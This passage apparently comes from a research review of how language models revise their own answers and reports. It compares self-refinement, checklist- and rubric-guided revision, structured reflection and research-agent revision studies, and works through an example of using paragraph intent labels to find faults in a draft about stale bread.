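If these rates held for a draft with 17 sound paragraphs and 3 faulty ones, revision would on average leave it with 0.7 fewer sound paragraphs under the neutral prompt, 0.2 fewer under the encouraging prompt, and 4 fewer under the fault-finding prompt. Nobody has measured such rates for paragraphs, and current models may do much better, but a prompt that demands faults is risky when most of the draft is sound. Zhang's results on BoolQ are similar. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell under all five revision prompts, and it fell least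 under the neutral one.

Revising only the answers that look doubtful can prevent harmful changes, but it can also block useful ones. Zhang trained a program to decide whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For one Qwen model on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer, and 86.0% when the program chose. For another Qwen model on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. In the loop, the intent labels would also determine whether the model revises a draft, so they could block useful repairs too.

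Repeating the process doesn't remove the problem. If the repair rate r and the damage rate d stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach r/(r + d), whatever the starting point. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, a set of answers that started at 85% accuracy would fall toward 75%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has a formula of the same form, in which the gap between accuracy and a fixed limit shrinks by a constant fraction each round.

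The rates probably change, because the easy errors disappear first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones. In its tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek stopped improving after one round, having corrected only 20% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by the third round. If the same is true of writing, a strong model's first draft will seldom lack an obvious definition, and its remaining faults will be in the plan of the argument, where they are harder to fix.

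### Refining, resampling and restating the task

A model with extra time could revise one answer or write several and choose among them. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Refining Over Resampling*, using mathematics problems and four small open-weight models. Each model wrote eight solutions, then spent four rounds continuing, criticizing and correcting the reasoning in each one. It then took the most common final answer. In the main baseline, the model took the most common answer from eight solutions without revising them.

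On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, refining raised accuracy from 29.4% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 49.8% to 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The strongest model gained the least, as expected from the accounting above.

Both methods produced eight solutions, but refining used more computation. With three steps in each of four rounds, each refined solution took 13 calls to the model instead of one. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test plain sampling with the same amount of computation. Their results show that refining can beat a small set of samples, but Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still applies.

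They also ran the method without the critique, so that the corrector saw only the reasoning. The scores on MATH500 were:

| Model | Eight samples, no refining | Refining without critique | Refining with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The critique helped both models, but it accounts for only 2.4 points of the smaller model's 28.6-point gain. Most of the improvement came from working through the solution again. The critique also adds a model call in each round, so its small effect may partly reflect the extra computation.

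Voting over final answers hides many bad revisions, because an error in one solution rarely changes the result. Reports have no final answer to vote on, so voting can't protect a report from a bad revision. Bilal and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for open-ended outputs.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the critique altogether. In the method they describe in *Beyond Output Critique*, the model reads the problem and its first answer, then restates the task in general terms, including its variables, its constraints and the kind of problem it is. It uses this description to write a new answer. They compared the method with Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. The average accuracies after one round were:

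| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Restating the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

Restating the task did better for all four models, and Self-Refine made three of them worse. Some of the sets are very small, and a puzzle's description can include instructions for solving it, which are rarely available for a report. Still, the result suggests that a model may gain more from reconsidering what the task requires than from looking for faults in its answer.

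For a report, the model could list what a reader needs to follow the answer, and in what order, before looking at the paragraph labels. It could then compare the labels with that list. Nobody appears to have tested this on long documents.

An easy check helps self-correction only if the model carries it out and then leaves correct answers alone. One of the puzzles, the Game of 24, requires the model to combine four numbers to make 24, and anyone can verify the result with a little arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues had named it as a task well suited to self-correction. Yet Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%, changing 37.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 5.1% from wrong to right. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.3% to 33.7%.

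### How checkable is paragraph structure?

Judging the structure of a draft involves several kinds of question, and some are much easier to check than others. In a report on tides, they might include:

| Question | What the model has to examine | Closest tested task |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paragraph labeled "definition" say what a neap tide is? | One sentence, which it can quote | SAT |
| Does the report use "neap tide" before defining it? | Two places in the text | SAT |
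| Do two paragraphs make the same point? | Both paragraphs, and a judgment of how similar they are | BBEH |
| Should the comparison of tidal ranges come before the history? | The whole report, and what its readers know | Codenames |

The first two questions are fairly easy to check. The model can examine the draft one part at a time, as with the list of politicians, and another reader could confirm the answer. The evidence from SAT gives some reason to expect useful repairs here, provided the model quotes the sentences it relies on.

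In SAT the conditions are fixed, but in the revision loop the model writes the labels itself. If a paragraph doesn't match its label, the model can remove the mismatch by changing the label, without improving the report. The label, rather than the paragraph, may also be wrong. Intents saved before writing would be a fixed standard, though the original plan may have been poor.

Questions about order are more open-ended. Several arrangements may work, and the model has to weigh them as it weighs clues in Codenames. Gemini's gains show that a second opinion can help in such cases, but Claude's loss shows that it can also replace a good choice with a worse one. When the model revises a report, it has no partner whose guesses reveal whether the new arrangement worked. Its own preference is weak evidence, because models tend to overrate their own text.

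Self-Refine's largest gains came on open-ended tasks, which is the best reason for optimism about revising without outside feedback. But those outputs were short, and people could compare the two versions quickly. In the dialogue task, people could prefer the refined replies because they added information, whereas a report with a muddled structure may need a paragraph cut or moved.

Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, a task closer to long-form writing, that tested nine models on seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently. It also made the text more like the reviser's usual writing instead of correcting the draft's particular errors.

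A model revising a report alone might respond to a request for more coherent text by adding connecting words and smoothing the transitions. This would improve cohesion but leave a misplaced paragraph where it was. One way to limit this would be to have the model first settle the order of the paragraphs from a list of their intents, without rewriting any sentences, and only then let it change the wording.

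## Turning labels into specific criticisms

Turning a label into a criticism requires a standard for judging the paragraph, because the label only describes what the paragraph does. *Beyond Text Generation* (2022) presents a tool that summarizes a writer's paragraphs, and notes that these summaries describe the text without evaluating its quality. In the revision loop, the model has to supply the standard itself.

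### From labels to a list of faults

Labels can help a model find four kinds of fault, each through a different comparison:

| Fault | What the model compares |
|---|---|
| A paragraph does not do what its intent promises | The paragraph's text and its intent |
| No paragraph performs a function the question requires | The needs of the question and the whole set of labels |
| Two paragraphs perform the same function | The rationales of the two paragraphs |
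| The draft uses a term before defining it | The first use of the term and the position of its definition |

A paragraph's type label is rarely enough to support a specific criticism. Two paragraphs labeled "definition" are not duplicates if one defines a neap tide and the other a spring tide, so the model has to compare their rationales. The model also needs a separate list of what the question requires to find functions missing from the draft, because they have no paragraph to label.

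One way to find all four faults is as follows:

1. **List the needs.** The model reads only the request and lists what a good answer has to do.
2. **Label the paragraphs.** For each paragraph, the model gives a type and a rationale, and quotes the sentence that does the work.
3. **Match needs to paragraphs.** The model fills in a grid with a row for each need and a column for each paragraph. It marks a cell only if it can quote a sentence in that paragraph that meets the need.
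4. **Read the grid.** An empty row is a missing function, and a row with two marks is a possible duplicate. An empty column is a paragraph that meets none of the listed needs.
5. **Check each intent.** The model looks for quotations that don't do what the rationale claims, and for labels that differ from the intents it saved before writing.
6. **Check the terms.** For each technical term k, let u(k) be the position in the draft where the term first appears and d(k) the position where the draft defines it. There is a fault if u(k) comes before d(k).
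7. **Write the instructions.** Each one names the paragraph, quotes the evidence, describes the change and lists what should stay. The model combines instructions that affect the same paragraph.

The model lists the needs before reading the draft because it might otherwise just list what the draft contains. The grid only suggests where to look for problems. An opening paragraph may state an answer that a later one explains, which puts two marks in the same row even though nothing is wrong. An empty column may mean that the list of needs is incomplete.

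A missing function is probably the hardest of the four faults to repair well, because it needs new text and, in a report with citations, may need new sources too. The usual edits after a reverse outline, such as moving or merging paragraphs, work only with existing text.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks, "Why does bread go stale, how should I store it, and can I rescue a loaf that is already stale?" The model writes five short paragraphs and labels them:

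| | Content | Type | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loaf loses its softness within days, mainly because of retrogradation. | Exposition | Introduces the problem |
| 2 | The inside turns firm, the crust turns leathery and the smell fades. | Cause-effect | Explains why bread goes stale |
| 3 | Retrogradation is the process in which starch that swelled during baking slowly forms crystals, which makes the bread firm. | Definition | Defines the technical term |
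| 4 | Wrap the loaf well and keep it in the fridge, because cold slows staling. | Problem-solution | Tells the reader how to store bread |
| 5 | Slice the loaf first, so that you can take what you need from the fridge. | Problem-solution | Gives advice on storage |

The question has three needs, and the grid shows which paragraphs meet them:

| Need | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
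| Explain the cause of staling | | | ✓ | | |
| Give advice on storage | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Explain how to rescue a stale loaf | | | | | |

The third row is empty, so the draft never answers the last part of the question. Paragraphs 4 and 5 serve the same purpose. Paragraph 2 is meant to give a cause but describes only effects, and the model can't quote a sentence that gives one. Paragraph 1 uses "retrogradation" two paragraphs before the draft defines it.

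The model could turn these faults into four instructions:

1. In paragraph 1, replace "retrogradation" with "a change in the starch".
2. Combine paragraphs 2 and 3. Describe the firm texture first, then explain how retrogradation causes it. Keep the definition.
3. Combine paragraphs 4 and 5. Keep the advice on wrapping and slicing.
4. Add a final paragraph on how to rescue a stale loaf.

The second instruction shows why the model should look at the faults together. If it repaired paragraph 2 alone, it would add an explanation of the cause that paragraph 3 already gives.

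The draft also contains an error that the model cannot find from the labels alone. Bread goes stale faster in a fridge than at room temperature because its starch crystallizes faster in the cold, though freezing nearly stops the process. Paragraph 4 therefore gives bad advice, even though its label is accurate, its rationale is true and it addresses part of the question. If the model follows the third instruction, the paragraph will be neater but give the same bad advice. To catch the error, the model has to check the claim against a source or its own knowledge of bread.

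Literature reviews can have a less obvious fault of this kind. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), a practical guide, describes an exercise in which a model presented two competing theories as complementary. The label "compare-contrast" could still fit such a paragraph. The guide recommends making a reverse outline of the model's draft, comparing it with the writer's own conceptual framework, and asking the model to fill specific gaps, as well as asking it directly which papers contradict each other. This advice is based on one exercise, and the writer supplies the framework, which the model would not have in an unaided loop.

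### Revision with and without a list of requirements

The best evidence that a specific list of faults helps a model revise comes from *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems, the humanities and social sciences 19%, statistics 16% and law 14%. The sources include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 checks answers against each one. In a sample, its results matched those of human experts 90% of the time.

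A model writes a first answer and then has four chances to revise it. In self-refinement, the prompt only tells it to continue improving the answer or to stop if nothing is left to improve. In guided refinement, the prompt lists the checklist items that the last answer failed, reworded as instructions. "Does the response explain…?" becomes "The response should explain…". Lee and colleagues tested 34 models in all. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied every item on their checklists:

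| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Both methods allow the same number of revisions, so the large difference can't come from extra attempts. The smallest model in the table still failed most of the time with guidance, which suggests that it often could not follow an instruction even when it was told what to fix.

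This measure is strict because one failed item counts as much as ten. Gemini's first answers already satisfied 72.5% of all checklist items, and its self-refined answers satisfied 71.4%. GPT-5 improved from 53.4% to 58.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of DeepSeek's loss came in its second revision, when 19.1% of all items went from satisfied to failed and 8.1% went from failed to satisfied.

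Results also differed by field. In law, where the answers are essays, self-refinement raised the share of fully satisfactory answers by 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini. In science and mathematics, changes for the leading models ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 points. GPT-5, by contrast, did poorly in law and well in mathematics and statistics, so the law results only weakly support unaided revision of long prose.

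Lee and colleagues then tested whether the models were failing to find the faults or failing to fix them. They gave two models the complete checklist after the first answer, without marking which items the answer had failed:

| Model | First answer | One revision with checklist | Four revisions with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |

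Without the checklist, Gemini scored only 31.3. With guided refinement it scored 94.7, and the checklist alone accounted for 44.5 points of the 63.4-point difference, or 70%. For Llama, the checklist accounted for 67%. Both models could therefore find and fix many of their own faults once they were given the requirements. Telling them which items had failed accounted for the remaining third or so.

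In another experiment, guided refinement gave the models feedback on only half of the checklist. They fixed those items but continued to do poorly on the rest. A revision loop is likely to have the same weakness. If its list of needs omits how to rescue stale bread, the model may improve everything else and still leave that part of the question unanswered.

The gains partly reflect the benchmark's design, because GPT-4.1 graded the revisions on the same checklist items that the models had used to revise. The models also saw the checklist only after their first answer, so Huang and colleagues' objection about weak first prompts applies. The checklist might have helped as much, with less computation, if the models had received it before they started writing. The self-refinement prompt was very bare, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting could change the results, so the low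 scores don't show that a structured critique would fail.

### Where the requirements come from

Most of the RefineBench checklists come from reference answers, so using intent labels as a checklist may not bring similar gains. Three language models read each problem and its reference answer, then wrote questions about what made that answer good. Lee and colleagues edited the questions and removed the 1.1% that the reference answer failed. Experts with PhDs judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items appropriate for grading.

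Good grading questions can reveal a lot about the answer. One problem requires picking the three fully correct entries from a list of eight kinds of mimicry, camouflage or warning signal, each with two species and a trait. Its checklist would give a model the solution, because one item is whether the response selects 1, 4 and 8. Another item, whether the numbers are in ascending order, would only repeat an instruction already in the problem.

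Lee and colleagues don't report separate results for these two kinds of item, so the rise from 31.3 to 75.8 combines the benefit of knowing what a good answer must do with the benefit of seeing parts of the answer. Labels can provide at most the first benefit, so the RefineBench gain is probably far larger than a labeling loop could achieve.

Other revision experiments give the model similar help. In *RAVEL* (2026), the prompt for one editing task shows the reviewing model a machine-written passage along with the human original, described as an "Ideal Reference". The reviewer then writes advice as if it had seen only the draft. A model that revises its own report has no such original.

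Information theory gives a precise way to state the difference. Let F be the faults in the draft, x the request, y₀ the draft, L the labels and C a checklist made from a reference answer. The conditional mutual information I(F; L | x, y₀) measures how much the labels reduce uncertainty about the faults for an ideal reader who already has the request and the draft. If the model generates the labels from x and y₀ alone, then:

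- I(F; L | x, y₀) = 0
- I(F; C | x, y₀) can be greater than 0

An ideal reader would therefore learn nothing from the labels. The case for labels depends on the way intermediate work can help real models use information they already have. Writing out a long division makes the answer much easier to find, even though it adds no information about the two numbers. Labels could likewise make it easier to notice that two paragraphs ten pages apart do the same thing.

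Saved intents are different, because the draft may not reveal the original plan. Here are the possible sources of a standard, with what each could add:

| Source of the standard | What it can add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Requirements and parts of the solution | RefineBench, *RAVEL* |
| The author's own framework | What the author knows and wants | *Writing literature reviews with AI* |
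| Intents saved before writing | The model's original plan | The revision loop |
| The request | An explicit list of what the answer needs | The revision loop |
| The draft | A shorter description of what is already there | The revision loop |

### Criteria made from the request

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the study of intents, is closer to the proposed loop. It generates a rubric from a writing request, without using a reference answer or the draft. The rubric lists qualities and describes each level of performance for them.

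A language model builds the rubric in three stages. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request and explains how a reader could observe each one. It then merges overlapping proposals and drops minor ones, leaving 5 to 8. Finally, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance for each quality. For the quality of an argument, these levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection. Zhao, Zu and colleagues used such rubrics mainly for training, but they also tested them as feedback for models that received no further training.

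In that test, a model writes a draft, gets an assessment based on the rubric, and revises. The process stops when a draft earns 90% of the available points or after four revisions, in which case the highest-scoring draft is kept. The researchers measured the results on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests in fields such as law, finance, literature and education. A separate model scored the final texts on the benchmark's own criteria, so the gains don't come simply from grading the texts on the rubric that guided the revisions.

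The first column of scores below comes from the study's main comparison, in which the same models answered directly. The other columns give scores after revision with rubrics from people, the large model Kimi-K2, and RubricGen-4B, a small model the researchers trained to write rubrics. The maximum score is 1.

| Writer | Direct answer | Human rubrics | Kimi-K2 rubrics | RubricGen-4B rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
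| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.864 |

Every combination improved on the direct answer, and the generated rubrics did at least as well as the human ones. The most relevant result is probably that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score rose from 0.796 to 0.840 when it revised its work with rubrics it had written itself. The rubrics added no outside knowledge of what a good answer contains, so this result suggests that an explicit standard can help even when the model derives it from the request alone. But the description of the procedure is unclear about which model applied the rubrics to the drafts, so this may not have been fully intrinsic self-correction.

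Part of the gain may also come simply from extra attempts. The revising models could produce up to five drafts and keep the best, while the direct answers were single attempts, so Huang and colleagues' objection about extra computation applies here too. In tests with two other writers, most of the improvement came within the first three drafts, which suggests that a few attempts are enough.

The rubrics also helped some aspects of the writing more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got its best overall score with rubrics from RubricGen-4B, but it scored 0.820 on length requirements with those rubrics and 0.840 with human ones. None of these scores measures coherence separately.

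*Writer-R1* supports the first step of the procedure above, in which the model lists the needs of the question. It offers no evidence about labels, because the models revised without labeling paragraphs. Its rubrics can identify a weak argument without showing which paragraph is responsible, and labels might help the model find that paragraph. If so, the model would find most faults using the list of needs and use the labels mainly to locate them.

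### When a fixed format gets in the way

A procedure with a grid, fixed types and set fields could also make a model's criticism worse. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested a rigid format with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 100 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model was told that it had failed, wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and tried again, for up to five attempts.

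In one condition, the model reflected in ordinary prose. In the other, it had to name the first serious error, assign it a category, and give a rule for correcting it. There were five categories: looking in the wrong place, failing to connect two facts, inventing information, drawing a wrong conclusion, and using the wrong answer format. Software blocked any output that did not fit the required structure.

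Accuracy was 50% with free reflection and 38% with the fixed format. With the fixed format, the model missed 23 questions that it had answered correctly with free reflection, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The model blamed the answer format in 96 of its 100 first reflections, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis in every remaining attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and attributes it to the effort of satisfying strict formatting rules, which left the small model less able to examine its reasoning. The model also used the most reasoning tokens on questions it got wrong only with the fixed format, about 4,000 on average, compared with 2,850 on questions it answered correctly with both methods.

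Some of the formatting diagnoses were right. Asked over how many centuries a group of dwellings had been built, the model answered "Three", and the grader rejected this because the expected answer was "three centuries". With free reflection, the model recognized that its answer was correct but badly phrased, but repeated it anyway. With the fixed format, it wrote a rule containing the exact phrase and succeeded on the next attempt. A specific instruction can evidently be more useful than a thoughtful explanation if the diagnosis is correct.

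The experiment has other limits. Zhou chose 55 of the 100 questions because free reflection had solved them in an earlier run, which may have favored that method. The fixed format also changed several things at once, so the harm could have come from the strict syntax, the list of categories or the demand for a single first error. Larger models may do much better. The task was question answering, where a strict grader makes formatting errors unusually common.

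Even so, a model in a revision loop could fall back on "add a transition" as a criticism, much as it falls back on "exposition" as a label. It would be safer to let the model describe the problem in its own words, with a quotation, before choosing a category. The categories should include "other" and "no fault". Zhou suggests temporarily lifting the restrictions when the model repeats a correction that has not worked, and the loop could easily include this.

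### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have tested the whole process, from labels to criticism to revision. Zhao and colleagues did not include the revision step, and the experiments with checklists and rubrics were run without labels.

A direct test would have to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the list of needs. Researchers could give copies of the same drafts to one model under five conditions:

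| Condition | List of needs | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Plain revision | No | No |
| Needs only | Yes | No |
| Labels only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Both, with the labels shuffled among the paragraphs | Yes | Wrong |

Every condition should use about the same amount of computation. Comparing "both" with "needs only" would show whether labels add anything once the model knows what the question requires. The shuffled labels would show whether the labels' content matters or whether the model benefits merely from going through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Researchers could also plant known faults, such as a term defined too late or two paragraphs that serve the same function, to see which ones the labels help a model find.

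## Revising without losing what was sound

The model has to carry out its list of instructions without damaging the rest of the draft. In a report on tides, it can add a missing sentence to the definition of a neap tide and leave everything else alone. But if the report compares tidal ranges before it explains what causes tides, the model has to move whole paragraphs. If the report follows the wrong plan, the model may have to rewrite it.

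### Small and large changes

| Change | Fault it can repair | Sound text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a sentence | A definition omits the essential point | The facts and citation in that sentence |
| Move a paragraph | A comparison comes before the terms it needs | Links to the paragraph's old and new neighbors |
| Merge two paragraphs | Both make the same point | Details that only one of them contains |
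| Rewrite the document | The argument follows the wrong plan | Every claim and citation |

Structural faults usually need one of the last three changes, because no single sentence contains the fault. Moving a paragraph is the safest of these because a program can do it without altering a word, though a phrase like "this effect" may then refer to the wrong thing. When the model merges paragraphs or rewrites the document, it has to rewrite text that was already sound, and it can drop any claim, change its meaning or lose its citation.

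Suppose a draft contains 60 sound claims, and the model loses or distorts 5% of the claims it rewrites. On average, it then damages 0.05 claims by editing a sentence with one claim, 0.4 by merging two paragraphs with eight claims, and 3 by rewriting the whole draft. These numbers are invented, but experiments with research agents suggest that real losses from a rewrite can be much larger.

### Research agents with specific feedback

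A deep research agent is a program that uses a language model to search the web and write a long report with citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that surveyed work on self-improvement, tested how well five such agents revise their reports. OpenAI's agent and Perplexity's Sonar are commercial products, LangChain's is open software that ran on OpenAI models, and Tongyi and DR Tulu are fully open.

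The agents answered 266 research questions from three collections. Each question had an expert-written rubric, with an average of 13 to 26 requirements depending on the collection. A model judge gave each requirement a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted average of these scores is the report's coverage. The agent then revised its report after one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Content:** a request, worded as a user might word it, to fix one requirement that the report had not fully met.
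- **Format:** a request to change only the presentation, for example by adding a glossary.
- **Self-reflection:** the single instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The incorporation rate is the share of requests that the agent carried out. If sᵢ is the score for requirement i before the revision and sᵢ′ the score after it, the break rate is:

(number of requirements with sᵢ > 0 and sᵢ′ < sᵢ) / (number of requirements with sᵢ > 0)

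The agents carried out 90 to 94% of the content requests and 85 to 99% of the format requests. Yet coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and feedback. Each cell below gives the change in coverage, averaged over the three collections, followed by the break rate:

| Agent | Self-reflection | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −2.1 / 14.9% | −5.9 / 29.7% | −3.2 / 14.8% |
| Sonar | −5.9 / 20.5% | −10.1 / 34.3% | −14.5 / 27.8% |
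| LangChain | +3.6 / 8.5% | −8.5 / 38.6% | −6.4 / 23.9% |
| Tongyi | −0.3 / 9.9% | −5.0 / 31.5% | −7.4 / 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | −0.5 / 11.4% | +0.3 / 23.5% | −2.1 / 14.0% |

The losses after format feedback are the most surprising, because the agents could have followed it without changing the content. One agent received feedback to vary the sentence lengths in a profile of the software company Palantir. It made the sentences livelier but dropped most of a paragraph about the company's stock market listing.

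These losses are probably real. Two of the researchers checked the judge's scores for 30 broken requirements, before and after revision, and agreed with about 96% of them.

The share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell, by 14 to 15 points for OpenAI's agent after both content and format feedback.

Chen and colleagues continued giving content feedback on 75 of the questions until each agent had written four reports. Three agents gradually improved their coverage, while Sonar and Tongyi made little progress or got worse. By the fourth report, the agents' coverage was 9 to 26 points lower than it would have been if they had fulfilled every request and broken nothing. They also undid their own repairs. Sonar's second report satisfied 90% of the requests Sonar had received by then, but its fourth satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, even though the earlier requests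 were still in its input.

Feedback that listed several unmet requirements at once produced larger gains in coverage and lower break rates. It therefore seems better for a revision loop to collect instructions and apply them together than to rewrite the report after each one.

Most of these agents ran on models that are now old. In a check with o3, a stronger OpenAI model, the break rate after content feedback was 19.1%, but the check covered only ten questions.

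### "Reflect and revise"

The self-reflection condition is the closest to an unaided revision loop, since the agent has to find the faults itself. The presentation score in the next table comes from ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as logical order, repetition, transitions, headings and lists. All figures are averages over the three collections:

| Agent | Presentation, first report | Change in presentation | Change in supported share of cited claims |
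|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.9 | +1.5 | −6.6 |
| Sonar | 90.2 | +4.4 | −61.3 |
| LangChain | 99.7 | −0.1 | −5.5 |
| Tongyi | 99.5 | −0.3 | not measured |
| DR Tulu | 97.8 | −1.4 | −4.1 |

Presentation improved in every collection, by 2.5 to 6.0 points for Sonar and 0.7 to 2.9 points for OpenAI's agent. But both agents also covered less of the required content, and a smaller share of their cited claims was supported. Sonar's revised report had no citations in 68% of cases. A loop that checked only organization would have accepted many of these revisions.

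Even the gains in presentation scores are weak evidence that the reports became more coherent. Sonar's first reports consistently failed the question about using lists and tables, so later drafts could gain points through formatting alone. The other agents started so close to 100 that an improvement would hardly show in their scores.

LangChain's agent was the only one whose coverage clearly rose. On average, its revised reports contained about 73 claims instead of 62, but the number supported by a cited source rose by less than two. It gained coverage largely by adding material, much of it without evidence. The small drops in coverage for Tongyi and DR Tulu were not statistically significant.

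Every agent broke fewer requirements when revising through self-reflection than when revising from content feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when given a specific target. But repeating the instruction to reflect lowered coverage and citation quality further.

### Feedback about the research process

Broader feedback produced much better first revisions in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, June 2026). The study ran three models in LangChain's agent on 50 research tasks. After each report, GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the requirements the report had met and missed. For example, if a report covered a topic in general but missed most of the details, the feedback would direct the agent to study that topic in more depth. Each message covered two or three of these patterns without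 repeating the rubric.

Each cell below gives the change in the overall score, out of 100, followed by the numbers of requirements gained and lost. The changes in the last column are relative to the first guided revision:

| Model | Self-reflection | First guided revision | Second guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.4 (174 / 112) | +15.4 (393 / 126) | +1.3 (237 / 211) |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.1 (158 / 145) | +11.4 (374 / 166) | −5.0 (219 / 281) |
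| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.5 (199 / 198) | +8.2 (301 / 166) | +4.0 (197 / 123) |

Self-reflection again brought almost no improvement. It also lowered all three models' presentation scores by 1.3 to 4.9 points, so the improvement that Chen and colleagues saw in two agents is not a general pattern. Guidance helped mainly because the models met many more new requirements. With guidance, the two GPT models lost slightly more of the requirements they had already met than they did with self-reflection.

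These gains seem to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, whose content feedback lowered coverage for four of the five agents. The difference is most likely due to the scope of the feedback. Each of their content requests concerned a single requirement, so even a perfect repair could rarely make up for the damage elsewhere in the report. By contrast, with guidance on two or three themes, the first revision met an average of six to eight new requirements per report, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues also found that longer lists of requests work better, which supports this explanation.

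The studies also count damage differently. Sabharwal and colleagues treated every requirement as either met or unmet, while the earlier study also counted a fall from full to partial credit toward its break rate. The studies used different questions and judges too.

One comparison holds more of the setup constant, because both studies ran LangChain's agent mainly or entirely on GPT-4.1-mini. Self-reflection had similar effects in both, raising coverage by 3.6 points in one study and the overall score by 2.4 in the other. The effects of specific feedback differed much more, with a single content request lowering coverage by 8.5 points and broad guidance raising the overall score by 15.4. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of feedback on the same tasks.

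The guidance also came from the rubric that the judge later used for grading. A revision loop has no such rubric, so its results will likely be closer to those for self-reflection.

The second guided revision shows that rewriting a good report can make it worse. GPT-4.1 lost more requirements than it gained, and the reports it made worse had averaged 66.2 points before this revision, compared with 44.7 for those it improved. LangChain's agent plans, searches and writes the whole report again each time, and GPT-4.1 kept only 1.8% of the five-word sequences in its previous report and 27% of the web addresses it had cited. DeepSeek kept 26.7% of the sequences and 54% of the addresses. It lost 9.0% of the requirements it had met, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1. Keeping more of the old text may have protected what was sound in it, but this pattern comes from just three models, and DeepSeek's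 reports also grew to more than 10,000 words.

### Edits meant to improve coherence

The agents in these studies mostly had to add or correct content, while an older study, *DECOR* (Zhang, Diaz and colleagues, 2024), looked at small edits for coherence. Two experienced teachers read 100 essays by English learners, sentence by sentence. When a sentence did not fit the preceding text, they chose one or more reasons, such as an unclear reference or an irrelevant point, and made the smallest change that would repair it. They flagged 446 of 1,352 sentences. Only 213 rewrites remained after the researchers excluded deletions, so the teachers apparently thought that many of the flagged sentences should be deleted.

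The researchers trained small models to rewrite such sentences, with or without the reason for the incoherence. According to GPT-4, including the reason raised the share of acceptable rewrites from 75.1% to 77.5% for a Llama 3 model and from 74.7% to 75.6% for a Llama 2 model. The test had 213 sentences, so the gains were five rewrites for Llama 3 and two for Llama 2. A human judge who compared 100 of the Llama 2 rewrites favored the version with reasons more clearly, but that judge was one of the researchers. Stating a reason may help, but the effect was far smaller than the 13-point difference in *CriticGen*.

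An example in the annotation guide shows how an edit for coherence can change the facts. A writer argues that fewer people will drive because gas is getting more expensive, then adds that scientists are finding ways to make gas cheaper. In the suggested rewrite, scientists are researching alternative sources of energy instead. The new sentence fits the argument but makes a different claim. In a report with citations, the source cited for the original sentence might not support the new one.

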